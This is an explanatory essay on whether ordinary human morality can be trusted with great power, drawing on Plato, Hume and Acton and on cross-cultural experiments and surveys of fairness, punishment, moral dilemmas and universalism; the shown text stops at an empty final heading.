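# Human moral diversity and whether ordinary ethics can be trusted with great power

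## What does it mean to trust ordinary ethics with great power?

Ordinary ethics means the moral beliefs and habits that typical people act on, rather than a worked-out philosophical theory. It includes keeping promises, paying debts, looking after your children and resenting cheats. Most people learn it from family, religion and law, and they practise it among others who are about as strong as they are and can answer back. Great power is the ability to impose your will on many people who cannot effectively resist or retaliate. Absolute monarchs have had it over their subjects, and invading armies over populations without comparable weapons. Philosophers and historians have long disputed whether a morality that works fairly well among neighbours would still work for people with that much power.

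Trusting ordinary ethics with great power means predicting that people who cannot resist would still fare acceptably because the holder's own morality would provide restraint and guidance. The prediction could be wrong even if typical people are decent, since daily life seldom shows what they would do if nobody could stop them. Power comes in degrees. Every ruler so far has needed soldiers, clerks and tax collectors, any of whom might refuse an order. The most extreme case is godlike capability, in which technology lets the holder reshape the world almost at will. Nobody has ever had it, so claims about it rest on reasoning from lesser cases.

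### Gyges, Hume and Acton

The best-known early statement of the worry is in Plato's *Republic*, a dialogue from the fourth century BC. One speaker, Glaucon, reports an account of justice that he calls common but does not accept. On this account, people would most like to do wrong without being punished, and they most dread being wronged without being able to retaliate. Since they cannot be sure of the first or avoid the second, they agree not to wrong one another, and they call this agreement justice.

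Glaucon then tells of Gyges, a shepherd in Lydia who finds a gold ring that makes him invisible when he turns it on his finger. Gyges gets himself chosen as a messenger to the court, seduces the queen, kills the king with her help and takes the kingdom. Glaucon then imagines two such rings, one worn by a just man and the other by an unjust man. He says both men would steal, kill and free prisoners as they pleased, and "be like a God among men". He concludes that "wherever any one thinks that he can safely be unjust, there he is unjust."

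This thought experiment proves nothing about how people actually behave. Glaucon also claims more than the worry requires, since he allows no exceptions and it would be alarming if even a modest share of people were ready to abuse the ring. His brother Adeimantus does allow exceptions for a person whom a god has inspired to hate injustice and for one who has attained knowledge of the truth.

The dialogue closes with a tale that fits typical people better. In *The Myth of Er*, Plato describes dead souls choosing their next lives. The soul with the first choice seizes the greatest tyranny and only afterwards notices that this life includes eating his own children. He had spent his previous life in a well-ordered city and had been virtuous "through habit and without philosophy". In *Cephalus, the Myth of Er, and Remaining Virtuous in Unvirtuous Times*, DiRado takes the myth to show that conventional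 virtue depends on the laws and customs around it, and gives a person little guidance once those are gone. He distinguishes people who have absorbed their society's norms, so that the norms shape what they want, from people who behave well while wishing to do otherwise. Ordinary ethics covers both, and they look alike from the outside. Gyges may have been waiting for his chance all along, but the soul in the myth need not have been.

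In his 1741 essay *Of the Independency of Parliament*, the Scottish philosopher David Hume endorsed a maxim of political writers that, in designing a constitution, "every man ought to be supposed a knave", with no aim beyond private interest. Otherwise, the writers said, citizens have no security except the good will of their rulers, which is no security at all. Alexander Hamilton, a framer of the United States Constitution, later took the maxim from Hume.

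Hume thought the maxim that every man must be supposed a knave was true in politics yet "false in fact", since most people are not knaves. But he argued that people are more honest in private life than in public, because honour restrains a person acting alone. A member of a party can count on his own side's approval for whatever serves the party, and he soon learns to despise its opponents' complaints. On this account, a wrongdoer may act from loyalty as much as from greed.

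The most quoted remark on the subject comes from an argument about how to write history. On 5 April 1887 Lord Acton, a Catholic historian and a liberal, wrote to Mandell Creighton, an Anglican clergyman who had published a history of the papacy. *Acton-Creighton Correspondence* records their quarrel, which was partly over the medieval popes who set up the Inquisition, the Church's system for punishing heresy. Acton refused to judge popes and kings "with a favourable presumption that they did no wrong". He argued that any presumption should be against the holders of power and should grow with their power. "Power tends to corrupt and absolute power corrupts absolutely," he wrote, adding that "great men are almost always bad men", even when they have influence without authority.

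Those are different claims. If great men are mostly bad before they hold any office, office did not make them bad, and Acton treats corruption by authority as an additional evil. He supports neither claim with a comparison. He lists rulers who ordered murders, but no such list can show whether other people in the same position would have behaved better or worse. The historian Herbert Butterfield, in a text republished by the online library Eliohs, raised the further difficulty that if power corrupts whoever holds it, this might excuse a powerful person as much as condemn one.

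### The argument in four premises

Put together, these older worries suggest an argument that later evidence can test.

1. People's moral standards differ.
2. Most people give outsiders less weight than members of their own groups.
3. Dependence on others and fear of retaliation keep the results tolerable.
4. Great power removes those limits.

Therefore ordinary ethics, in the hands of someone with great power, could produce oppression or war.

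Differences in moral standards do limited damage among equals. If people who think heresy a crime live beside people who think it harmless, and neither side can crush the other, they will probably arrive at some sort of tolerance. Creighton, in his reply to Acton, asked whether tolerance was a virtue in the person who showed it or only came from "an equilibrium of parties". He suspected it was often the latter, and he was not sure how certain liberals of his day would treat him if they were in a majority. If one side gains great power, its standard becomes everyone's, which leads to oppression. There is a danger of war when two sides with incompatible standards both have great power, each dominating its own population and hoping to prevail over the other.

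An outsider is anyone beyond the groups a person identifies with, such as family, friends, faith, ethnic group or nation. Universalism is the degree to which a person is as altruistic toward outsiders as toward members of their own groups. Parochialism is favouring members of one's own group over outsiders, with or without hostility to them. A parent who spends more on her own child than on a stranger's is parochial, and few people would blame her for it, but the same preference seems harder to excuse in someone who controls both children's food supply.

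Much of the evidence comes from the dictator game, an experiment in which one person alone decides how to divide a sum of money. In the usual version, the "dictator" can keep as much as he likes and the other player cannot respond. The game is thus a very small-scale model of great power, though the sums are small and the dictator did nothing to win the position. Enke, Rodríguez-Padilla and Zimmermann (2019) point out that the standard game measures a trade-off between "me vs. you" without specifying who "you" is, so a generous dictator might be generous only to people he imagines to be like himself.

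To measure universalism, researchers use a version of the dictator game in which the chooser keeps nothing and divides the money between two other people. An even split counts as universalist. In *Universalism*, Cappelen, Enke and Tungodden (2025) asked people to split a hypothetical $1,000 between, for example, a friend and a stranger from the same country. The stranger's share varied widely from one country to another. People who are generous with their own money may well also be more even-handed between groups. In *Prosociality in the economic Dictator Game is associated with less parochialism*, Mosleh, Stewart and colleagues (2020) had 4,846 online workers play the standard game for real money and also randomly assigned them to teams. Those who gave more to a stranger identified less strongly with their own team over others. But the experimenters had just invented these teams, which are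 very different from nations or religions.

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart offered an explanation of why fear and dependence matter so much. In *Laws and Morals*, a chapter of his book *The Concept of Law*, he starts from what he calls truisms about human beings. One is that people can easily injure one another. Another is "approximate equality", meaning that no individual is so much stronger than the rest that he can dominate them for long without help, since even the strongest must sleep. Given these facts, people who want to survive have reason to accept rules of mutual forbearance. Hart stressed that the facts are contingent. If people were no longer vulnerable to one another, he wrote, one obvious reason for the rule against killing would vanish.

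In *Of Justice*, a section of his *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals*, Hume imagines a species of rational creatures living among humans but so weak in body and mind that they could never resist us or make us feel their resentment. He thought our humanity would oblige us to treat them gently, but justice would not apply, because justice exists for its usefulness among beings who can trouble one another. The creatures would hold their possessions only by our permission, and our compassion and kindness would be "the only check" on what we did to them. The commentary *Hume on Resentment* takes this to imply that, for Hume, true society includes only those who are roughly equal.

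Part of this is a theory of justice, which a reader can reject while still accepting the forecast. Many would say that the weak creatures have rights whether or not they can fight. Hume's own examples give the forecast mixed support. Europeans in the Americas, he wrote, imagined themselves to be in this position towards the Indians and threw off "all restraints of justice, and even of humanity". So compassion, the one check that should have survived, failed too, and Europeans only had to believe they were superior for this to happen. Hume's example of women points the other way. In his account, men acting together are strong enough to keep women in subjection, but women commonly break up the alliance through social skill and charm, and come to share in the rights of society. Attachment between the strong and the weak can therefore restrain the strong even where force does not.

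Great power frees any actual ruler from the old limits only in part. Hart argued that nobody dominates others for long without co-operation, and a tyrant gets plenty of it but also depends on it. Hume found a similar restraint in the British House of Commons. He thought it could have stripped the Crown of its powers whenever it liked, because it alone granted money. It held back because stripping the Crown would have gone against the interest of most of its members, many of whom hoped for offices from the Crown. Even when no outside force can stop a body, its members' divided interests may still restrain it. Godlike capability matters to the argument because a holder who could do without soldiers and officials would escape this limit too.

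Even if all four premises are true, they show only that oppression or war *could* follow. To show that either *would* follow, one must add that the motives left when fear and dependence are gone, such as conscience, pity and the habit of fairness, either are too weak to prevent disaster or push people toward it. Most of the disagreement is about this added premise. Someone who thinks people behave well mainly because they have absorbed their society's norms will expect much of their decency to survive a rise to power, while someone who accepts the common account of justice that Glaucon describes will expect almost none to survive.

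Hume also gives a reason for hope. He argued that if nature gave everyone more than they could want, nobody would bother with rules of property, and every other social virtue would flourish. A technology that gave people godlike power might create that abundance and remove many of their reasons for robbing and fighting one another. But abundance would not settle a dispute over heresy, and someone who used such power to pursue a single goal to the extreme might destroy much that the goal left out.

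### Three ways to fail

Trust in ordinary ethics could be misplaced for three different reasons, all of which appear in the correspondence between Acton and Creighton. People who gain power may abandon their ethics, as Gyges did and as Acton's sentence about corruption implies. The wrong kind of person may gain power, as one would expect if great men are mostly bad even without authority. People with power may also follow their ethics faithfully, with terrible results.

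Creighton thought the Inquisition's persecutors were acting faithfully on their ethics. He wrote that the medieval Church had a clear ideal of society, and that people at the time generally approved of the persecution that resulted. In his view, men who conscientiously thought heresy a crime had perhaps made an intellectual mistake rather than committed a moral crime. Acton rejected this as an excuse, but his own notes on the writing of history offer a similar explanation. He ranked killing from religious motives as morally the worst kind and traced it to *pars melior nostri*, the better part of us.

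Showing that power makes people abandon their ethics requires knowing what they believed and how they acted beforehand, and then finding that they broke their own standards once in power. A king who persecutes heretics may violate an observer's standards, but he has not abandoned his own if he already believed as a boy that heretics deserved it. The clearest evidence comes from experiments that assign power at random, because differences in who gets it cannot explain the result. But a few minutes in charge of a stranger's payment may reveal little about decades in charge of a country. It is also hard to tell a person whom power has changed from one who was pretending all along.

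If the trouble lies in who gains power, the evidence should show a selection effect, meaning that people who gain power already differed from others before they had it. One can test this by comparing people who seek high office with people who do not, before either group has power. A rougher test is to compare past rulers who fought their way to a throne with those who inherited one. If the heirs did about as much harm as the usurpers, selection would explain little, although a royal upbringing is also unusual.

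The hardest of these cases to establish is the one in which someone follows his ethics faithfully and the results are terrible, because nearly every oppressor claims a good motive. Useful evidence would include private letters that match the public speeches, persecution that continued even when it harmed the persecutor's own interests, and approval from contemporaries who shared his morality and had nothing to gain. Acton advised historians to work from letters rather than from other histories, because he believed that no public man's reputation had ever survived the publication of his private correspondence. He wanted to expose hypocrites, but letters can also be evidence of sincerity. Surveys of how much moral weight people give outsiders are also relevant, since someone whose morality gives them little weight can do them great harm without violating his principles.

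## How widely do moral standards differ, and what do they share?

The more people's moral standards differ, the more it matters whose standards great power serves. In the fifth century BC, the Greek historian Herodotus told of a Persian king who asked some Greeks what would persuade them to eat their dead fathers. The king then asked some Indians, who did eat theirs, what would persuade them to burn the bodies. Both groups recoiled. Yet both seem to have thought that a son must honour his dead father, so the story doesn't show how deep the difference goes. To measure moral differences, researchers have to put the same choice to people in many places.

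### Splitting money in small societies

The ultimatum game is like the dictator game, except that the second player can refuse the offer. An experimenter gives a sum of money to a proposer, who offers part of it to a responder. If the responder accepts, they divide the money that way. If he refuses, neither gets anything. University students, who played in nearly all the early experiments, offer 40 to 45 percent on average, most often half, and refuse offers of 20 percent about half the time. If players cared only about money, responders would accept any offer above zero, and proposers who expected this would offer as little as possible.

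In 1996 the anthropologist Joseph Henrich got much lower offers from the Machiguenga, who farm small forest clearings in the Peruvian Amazon, which raised doubts about whether people everywhere behave this way. To find out whether the Machiguenga were an exception, Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2005), in *“Economic man” in cross-cultural perspective*, took the game to 15 small-scale societies of foragers, herders and small farmers. In all, 564 pairs played once, anonymously, for at least a day's wages. Average offers ranged from 25 percent among the Quichua of Ecuador to 57 percent among the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia. The Machiguenga average was 26 percent.

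Responders differed as much as proposers. Among the Tsimane of Bolivia, nearly half of the 70 offers were for 30 percent or less, and nobody refused one. The Hadza, hunter-gatherers in Tanzania, refused 43 percent of offers of 20 percent or less. Among the Au and the Gnau of Papua New Guinea, some proposers offered more than half, and some responders refused. Henrich and colleagues suggest that this reflects local customs of gift-giving. Someone who accepts a large gift there takes on a debt, which the giver may call in at an awkward time or in an unwelcome form, and ranks below the giver until then.

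Other groups also seem to have played in line with their everyday customs. A Lamalera crew that lands a whale divides it by fixed rules among the harpooner, the crew, the sailmaker and many others. The Orma, who herd cattle in Kenya, played a related game about contributing to a common fund. They recognised it as their *harambee*, a collection that households make for a road or a school, and gave generously. Across the 15 societies, two rankings accounted for 47 percent of the variance in average offers. One ranked the societies by how much people's livelihoods depended on cooperating outside the family, and the other by a combination of their involvement in markets and the size and political complexity of their communities.

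People did not behave as the purely selfish model predicts in any of these societies. *Evolution and the ultimatum game*, which summarises several later meta-analyses, reports the same result for studies across societies in general. An ultimatum offer is a poor measure of kindness, however, because a proposer may be generous only to avoid a refusal. In three of the societies the researchers also ran the dictator game, in which the other player cannot refuse. Average offers fell from 44 to 31 percent among the Orma, from 33 to 20 percent among the Hadza and from 37 to 32 percent among the Tsimane. Proposers in all three societies therefore gave less when the other player could not retaliate, but they still gave more than half as much as before, and the size of the drop varied by society.

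The samples were small, with only ten pairs in each of two societies, and the field methods varied. Hill, who ran the game among the Aché of Paraguay, explained it by comparing it to sharing the fat of a hunted animal, which may have nudged people toward equal shares. A second round fixed many of these problems. *Markets, Religion, Community Size, and the Evolution of Fairness and Punishment* (Henrich 2010) describes games with 2,148 people in 15 populations, ten of them new, under a standard procedure. Average dictator offers ranged from 26 to 47 percent. The share of its food that a community bought, rather than grew, hunted or fished, was the best predictor of these averages and alone accounted for 52 percent of the variation in them. Christians and Muslims also gave more than followers of local religions, but few participants followed local religions, and the difference disappeared once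 the analysis controlled for continent.

Markets depend on strangers dealing honestly with one another, so market societies plausibly teach people to be fair to strangers. If so, students who choose an even split in laboratory experiments are at least partly following a learned rule rather than a natural sense of fairness. But fair-minded people may also find it easier to build markets, and the data cannot show which came first.

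### Punishing the generous

*Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter, 2008) found moral differences among large modern societies when it let students punish one another, although students in different rich countries play the ultimatum game much alike. The study recruited 1,120 undergraduates of similar age and class in 16 cities. Each group of four played ten rounds together. In every round, each player received 20 tokens and chose how many to put into a common project. Each token in the project paid 0.4 tokens to all four members, so a player lost 0.6 tokens on every token he put in, while the group gained. If all four gave everything, each earned 32 tokens that round instead of 20.

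In one version of the experiment, the round ended there. In the other, the players saw what each member had contributed and could then pay one token to destroy three of someone else's. In every city, some players punished people who had contributed less than they had, and the severity differed only slightly between cities. But some players also punished people who had contributed as much as they had, or more. This hardly happened in Boston and Melbourne, while players in Muscat and Athens punished the generous about as severely as the free riders.

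The results for cooperation were dramatic.

| City | Average contribution out of 20, without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Istanbul | 5.4 | 7.1 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |

Melbourne's students were the least cooperative when nobody could punish them, giving half as much as Muscat's. With punishment they gave considerably more. It is hard to say from this which city had the better morals. The comparison does support the premise that fear of retaliation keeps ordinary behaviour tolerable, though retaliation only helps where people punish the right people.

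Herrmann and colleagues think revenge is the most likely reason people punished generous players, because players who had just lost tokens to punishment became more likely to punish high contributors, who were the obvious suspects. They also consider resentment of do-gooders, a taste for dominance, and the possibility that people in some societies are quicker to treat strangers as outsiders. Antisocial punishment was heavier in countries with a weak rule of law, and in countries whose citizens were more forgiving of tax evasion, benefit fraud and fare dodging. One group of students per city cannot represent a nation, and losing a few tokens is much less serious than a feud. The finding still matters because people in many places see revenge as a moral matter. A man who retaliates after a humiliation may believe that honour demands it, and he could do far more damage if he commanded an army.

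### Whom to save

Games about money leave out most of morality, including decisions about who should live or die. The largest study of those decisions used an online game about driverless cars. In *The Moral Machine experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) showed visitors a car whose brakes had failed and asked which of two groups it should kill. The groups differed in size and in their members' age, sex, fitness, social status and species. They also differed in whether they were passengers or pedestrians, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. Visitors from 233 countries and territories made 39.61 million decisions.

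People worldwide most strongly preferred saving humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Averaged over everything else in the scenarios, young characters were 49 percentage points more likely to survive than elderly ones. People also favoured women over men, the fit over the overweight and executives over the homeless, though less strongly. A German government commission had ruled in 2017 that no such system should discriminate by personal features such as age, so Germany's official ethics contradicted a preference that ordinary people share across most of the world.

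The 130 countries with at least 100 respondents fell into three broad clusters. The first contains North America and much of Europe. The second includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. The third contains Latin America, along with France and some territories it has influenced. The second cluster gave much less weight than the others to youth, and the third showed an unusually strong preference for saving women. In countries with larger gaps between rich and poor, people were more willing to save the high-status character. Inequality may be related to moral judgement more generally. *High economic inequality is linked to greater moralization* draws on a survey of 6,665 students in 35 countries and associates inequality with a stronger tendency to treat conduct as a moral matter.

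The visitors were self-selected, and they were probably younger and more comfortable with technology than their compatriots. Awad and colleagues take some reassurance from the clusters' resemblance to those found in earlier surveys of values. For the question of power, it matters more that the game didn't test whether people would sacrifice strangers for their own side. The characters were all strangers to the person judging, with no tie of family or nation, so the game measured only how people rank strangers against one another.

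Most countries shared the direction of the main preferences but differed in their strength. The same pattern appears in the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless a bystander diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. In another version, the bystander can stop the trolley only by pushing a large man off a bridge into its path. *Small-scale utilitarianism* reports that in earlier studies about four-fifths of people approved of diverting the trolley, but only about half approved of pushing the man. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, collected 70,000 responses to three such dilemmas and found the same qualitative pattern in every country, but large differences in how acceptable people thought the sacrifice was. The pattern also extends to people who neither use the internet nor have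 read philosophy, although *Small-scale utilitarianism* reports unusually high approval of sacrificing one person for five among small farmers in Nicaragua.

### Blame and forbidden conduct

People who agree that an act is wrong can still disagree about who deserves punishment for it. Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues (2016), in *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions in moral judgment*, told stories about theft, violence, poisoning and breaking a food taboo to 322 people in ten societies on six continents. In some versions the wrongdoer acted on purpose, and in others by accident, for example by taking someone else's bag because he thought it was his own. People in Los Angeles and in a Ukrainian village judged the accidents much less harshly than the deliberate acts. Himba herders in Namibia and villagers on the Fijian island of Yasawa drew a much weaker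 distinction. Every society made some allowance for intentions, but how much varied greatly between societies and between kinds of offence.

A rule that ignores intentions may be sensible among people of equal strength. If the victim's relatives will demand compensation whatever the excuse, everyone takes care, and no one has to guess what another person was thinking. A state that applied the same rule with modern means of detection could punish people for things they neither intended nor could have foreseen.

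The widest disagreements in surveys concern sex, reproduction and religion. *Global Views on Morality* (Pew Research Center, 2014) reported what people in 40 countries thought of eight practices, based on interviews between 2011 and 2013. In the median country, 78 percent called adultery morally unacceptable and 14 percent said the same of contraception. The share who called homosexuality unacceptable ranged from 6 percent in Spain to 98 percent in Ghana. These attitudes can change within a generation, so the figures describe only the survey period, but a dictator who enforced the majority view of either country would outrage most people in the other.

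Countries disagree far less about cheating the public. Herrmann and colleagues took national averages for attitudes to tax evasion, benefit fraud and fare dodging from the World Values Survey, a long-running series of interviews about beliefs. On a scale where 1 means the conduct is always justified and 10 means it never is, the lowest of 81 countries scored 6.75 and the highest 9.81. No country came close to approving of free riding. People are stricter in interviews than in life, and, as Athens shows, condemning free riders does not stop people from punishing those who contribute. But the contrast with homosexuality suggests that moral disagreement varies by subject and is smaller on questions of cooperation.

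### A shared core

Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019) tested that idea in *Is It Good to Cooperate?*. Their theory holds that morality consists of solutions to recurring problems of cooperation. It predicts that people everywhere will approve of seven kinds of behaviour: helping kin, helping your group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed goods fairly and respecting prior possession. They had readers search anthropologists' reports on 60 societies, chosen to be far apart geographically and culturally, and note each passage showing whether people thought one of these behaviours good or bad.

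Of 962 such judgements, 961 were favourable. The exception came from Chuuk, a group of islands in Micronesia, where an anthropologist reported that people admired open theft because it showed that the thief feared nobody. Not all of the seven appeared in every society, but most of them appeared in most societies, and about equally often in each region of the world.

Because reading by hand is slow, a larger follow-up study used software. In *Moral Universals*, Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024) compiled a dictionary of words associated with each of the seven behaviours and used software to count them in the passages about morality for 256 societies, including the original 60. Most of the seven again appeared in most societies and in all regions, with minor variations by region and by how people made their living. The results also matched the earlier hand-coding reasonably well. However, word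 counts can show only that a subject came up when people talked about right and wrong. They show much less about who owed what to whom.

The evidence has other limits. Anthropologists wrote these reports for their own purposes, often decades ago, and may have recorded the virtues they expected to find. When a report doesn't mention a virtue, the society may have lacked it, or the writer may have thought it too obvious to record, as with parents' love for their children. The theory's test is also fairly easy to pass, because it is only whether people think a behaviour good when no other consideration counts against it. A society that never praised courage or kindness to kin would be very strange. Still, a result of 961 to 1 is hard to attribute to biased reporting alone, and it counts strongly against the view that a morality can have any content at all.

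The agreement is much less reassuring once the seven goods conflict. Suppose an official has a job to fill, and his unemployed cousin and a better-qualified stranger both apply. Helping kin favours the cousin, while fair division favours the stranger. Two officials who accept both principles may give the job to different people, and each may think the other corrupt. The case from Chuuk could also be a conflict of this kind, in which courage counted for more than respect for property. The Moral Machine tested such conflicts on a huge scale. Participants from individualistic countries put more weight on saving the larger number, and those from collectivist countries put less weight on saving the young. If a car must hit either one child or two old men, people who share both preferences can still disagree about which way to steer.

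People who agree that help is good may still disagree about who is owed it. A man can follow the rule "help your group" by helping whichever group he counts as his own and ignoring everyone else. The Global Universalism Survey by Cappelen and colleagues shows large differences between societies on this question. None of the seven items on the list forbids cruelty to outsiders, and some could assist it. An inquisitor who was devoted to his family, loyal to his Church, brave, obedient to his bishop, honest about debts and scrupulous with other people's property would satisfy every item that people in 60 societies agree on, and he could still send heretics to be burned.

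So moral standards do share a core, but it covers how people treat members of their own group. A powerful person from any background will probably value some of what other people value, but won't necessarily apply those values to outsiders.

### More difference within countries than between them

The findings so far compare averages, but people in the same country also differ in what they call important in life. Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence Differences in Value Priorities?*, compared this variation with the variation between countries, using three large sets of surveys, two of which covered more than 60 countries each. Most values varied far more within countries than between them. The main exception was conformity, on which people in the same country agreed and countries differed. People nearly everywhere gave high priority to independence, close relationships and competence.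 For most values, then, asking whose culture would be safest with great power overlooks the larger differences between individuals.

The ultimatum games fit this picture. Although the 15 societies differed widely, a person's society accounted for only about 12 percent of the variance in individual offers. The other 88 percent lay within societies, so the typical gap between two members of the same society was about 94 percent (the square root of 0.88) as large as the gap between two people picked at random from the whole sample. In the second round, market involvement predicted each society's average offer well, but the full set of measurements, including religion, age, sex, income and education, explained only about a tenth of the variation in individual offers.

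Broad cultural labels predict behaviour even less well. *Individualism, Collectivism, and Allocation Behavior* describes a meta-analysis by Oosterbeek and colleagues of 75 sets of ultimatum game results, which found that a country's individualism score had no significant effect on offers or refusals. Neighbours can also differ more than distant peoples. The Achuar and Quichua of one Ecuadorian settlement intermarry and interact constantly, yet Achuar proposers offered 43 percent on average and Quichua proposers 25 percent, even though the researchers paired them at random, so both groups faced the same mix of responders.

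Nationality still matters. Some of the variation within a country is noise, because people misread a question or would answer differently next week, and this inflates the share attributed to differences between individuals. Small average differences between countries can also add up when many people act together, as when they vote for a law or refuse to obey one. The result for general values also does not hold for every specific issue. In a sample with equal numbers of Ghanaians and Spaniards from the Pew survey, nationality accounts for roughly 85 percent of the variance in whether people call homosexuality unacceptable. Ghana and Spain are the two extremes on this question, but no two countries differ comparably on the value of honesty or of caring for a friend.

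Nearly half a million participants in the Moral Machine experiment described themselves in a questionnaire, and their age, sex, education, income, politics and religion made almost no difference to their choices. People who share these traits could still disagree widely, so the result doesn't show that individuals hardly differ. Henrich and colleagues similarly found almost no consistent link between people's wealth, age, sex or schooling and whether they made a low offer.

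Because so much of the variation in morality lies between individuals, and their visible characteristics reveal so little about it, a ruler's background is weak evidence of what he would do. This makes it hard to decide whom to trust with power. If morality varied mainly between cultures, it would be fairly safe to choose anyone from a good culture.

### Would agreement on the facts end the disagreement?

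Some moral disputes are really disputes about facts. A person who believes that heresy sends souls to hell, and that burning one heretic will save a thousand others from it, may want to spare people from suffering, just as his opponent does. If he came to doubt hell, he might no longer want to burn heretics. Philosophers distinguish such factual disagreements from *fundamental* ones, which would remain even if both sides knew all the relevant facts and reasoned without error. People with very different moralities might converge as they learned more if most of their disagreement is factual. But if a good part of it is fundamental, no amount of knowledge would make it safe to give one side control over the other.

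In the 1940s, the American philosopher Richard Brandt looked for a fundamental moral disagreement. He lived for a time among the Hopi of Arizona and published the results in *Hopi Ethics* (1954). He learned that Hopi children would catch birds and tie strings to them as toys. The play was rough and the birds seldom lived long, but adults did not object. Brandt did, as most of his American readers would have, and he wondered whether the Hopi held some belief that explained the difference, such as that birds felt no pain or were rewarded after death. When he asked, he found no such belief, and his informants knew that the birds suffered. He cautiously concluded that the two peoples agreed about the facts and differed in their basic attitude to animals.

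Michele Moody-Adams, another American philosopher, thought Brandt had shown much less. In *Fieldwork in Familiar Places* (1997) she argued that it is extremely hard to establish that people from two cultures are judging the same act. Whether it is the same act depends on what it means to those who do it, and an outsider may never learn enough to be sure that no difference in meaning or belief remains. Brandt could rule out only the beliefs he thought to ask about. She also objected to treating a culture as though it held one view. The Hopi could disagree among themselves, and an informant who seems unconcerned about a practice may be reporting what his neighbours tolerate rather than what he would defend.

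The ultimatum games strongly support her first point. Among the Gnau, a large gift creates a debt, so it makes sense for a man to refuse 60 percent of the money, even though the figures alone make his idea of fairness seem bizarre. A student from Pittsburgh who expected to owe a stranger an open-ended favour might refuse too. In *Radical framing effects in the ultimatum game*, Lightner, Barclay and Hagen (2017) tested a related possibility by randomly assigning online workers to play either the plain game or a version with a story that presented the split as a currency exchange or a windfall. They expected offers to follow the custom for each situation, and in their title they call the effects of framing "radical". If a few lines of text can change what people offer, some of the variation between societies may come from what the game reminds people of. *Measurement in the Ultimatum and Dictator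 Games* raises the wider question of whether these games measure generosity at all.

But her argument also has a drawback. If no fieldwork could ever establish that two people share all the relevant beliefs, nobody could confirm a fundamental disagreement, even if such disagreements were common. Because of the same uncertainty, nobody could establish that a disagreement was merely factual either. The sensible course is to ask which explanation better fits a given case.

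John Doris and Alexandra Plakias took that approach in their essay *How to Argue about Disagreement* (2008). Their main example is the "culture of honour" that the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen described among white men in the American South. These men were more likely than northerners to approve of violence in response to an insult. In one experiment, employers around the country received a letter from a job applicant who admitted to having killed a man in a fight over his fiancée. Southern employers replied more sympathetically than northern ones. There was no such difference when the applicant admitted to stealing cars instead, so southerners were not simply more forgiving of crime.

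Northerners and southerners speak the same language, live under similar laws and presumably know the same facts about insults and violence. Doris and Plakias doubted that a factual mistake, bias or faulty reasoning on one side explained the whole difference, and they thought some of it would probably remain even if both sides knew all the facts. A critic can reply that southerners may believe an unanswered insult invites a worse attack. This may have been true in the herding communities to which Nisbett and Cohen traced the custom of answering insults with violence, where theft was common and there were few sheriffs. But the custom has outlasted the herding economy, and men who defend it talk about what a man ought to put up with, which is hard to restate as a prediction about what happens when an insult goes unanswered.

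They also discussed a case in which a police chief can prevent a deadly riot only by framing a man he knows to be innocent. In a small study by Doris and other colleagues, Chinese participants were more willing than Americans to accept this. Participants were told the consequences for everyone, which makes it harder to explain the difference as a disagreement about the facts, although some may have doubted the story and believed that the deception would eventually come out.

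None of these cases is conclusive, but the evidence fits a mixture of factual and purely moral disagreements, as one would expect. Some differences shrink when one learns what people believe about debts, spirits or danger. Others, such as how much an insult or a bird's pain matters, seem likely to remain. Even a factual disagreement can be practically permanent if it concerns God or the afterlife, because neither side knows of an observation that would settle it. Centuries of further inquiry might have changed the mind of a judge in a heresy trial, but that possibility did not help the person on trial.

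## How much do ordinary people care about outsiders?

A judge who thinks the accused is a heretic may still spare him out of compassion. If typical people held great power, the safety of outsiders would therefore depend partly on how much typical people care about those beyond their own groups. The largest study of this is the Global Universalism Survey, which Cappelen and colleagues ran as part of the 2020 Gallup World Poll. Interviewers questioned about 64,000 people, mostly by telephone, in 60 countries that hold 85 percent of the world's population.

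### Dividing $1,000

The interviewer asked people to imagine they had earned $1,000 and had to give it all away to two others with the same standard of living. The actual amount was in local currency, scaled to national income. In two of the questions, the recipients were a random stranger from the respondent's own country and an insider, such as a relative, a friend, a neighbour, or someone of the same religion or ethnic background. In another question, they were a random compatriot and a random person from anywhere in the world.

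On average, people gave the more distant recipient 37 percent of the money. Half of all decisions were even splits, and in 15 percent the more distant recipient got nothing. About 26 percent of respondents split the money evenly every time, while 17 percent gave the more distant person a fifth or less across the questions. Relatives received the most of any insiders in 55 of the 60 countries, and they received 22 percent more than people who only shared the respondent's religion.

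Country averages ranged from about 26 percent in China, India and Israel to 46 percent in Ethiopia. The survey found rich countries slightly less universalist than poor ones, although some psychologists had believed rich countries were unusually universalist. The correlation with income per person was only −0.24, which could be chance, and it came entirely from choices between people in the same country. National income made no difference to choices between a compatriot and a foreigner.

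Country explained only 8.4 percent of the variation in how individuals divided the money, although some of the remaining variation must come from people who misunderstood the questions. Age and sex made a small difference in almost every country. Men gave the more distant person about two percentage points less than women did, and older people gave about two points less than younger ones. Graduates were more universalist than non-graduates in rich Western countries but less universalist in poor and middle-income ones, which makes it doubtful that education itself teaches people to care about outsiders.

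Some of the differences between countries may have historical causes. Universalism was lower where extended families have traditionally been close-knit and where farmers relied on irrigation, which requires neighbours to work together. It was higher among people who had lived longer under democracy, even after Cappelen and colleagues allowed for age and country. If democracy was the cause, people can come to care more about outsiders within a lifetime. But the link with democracy is fragile, because it was no longer statistically significant when they analysed the answers without correcting apparent mistakes.

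Perhaps the most important finding for ordinary ethics is that people divided the money in almost the same way when asked to do what they thought was morally right. Half of the respondents, chosen at random, were asked this version of the question, and they gave insiders only 0.6 percentage points less than the others did. Telling people to assume that both recipients were equally good made no significant difference either. In VoxEU's *Moral universalism*, the same researchers conclude that most of the variation reflects disagreement about what is right. So people who favoured insiders were mostly not violating an impartial standard they privately accepted, and appealing to their consciences would not have led them to give the stranger much more.

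### How much does a stranger count?

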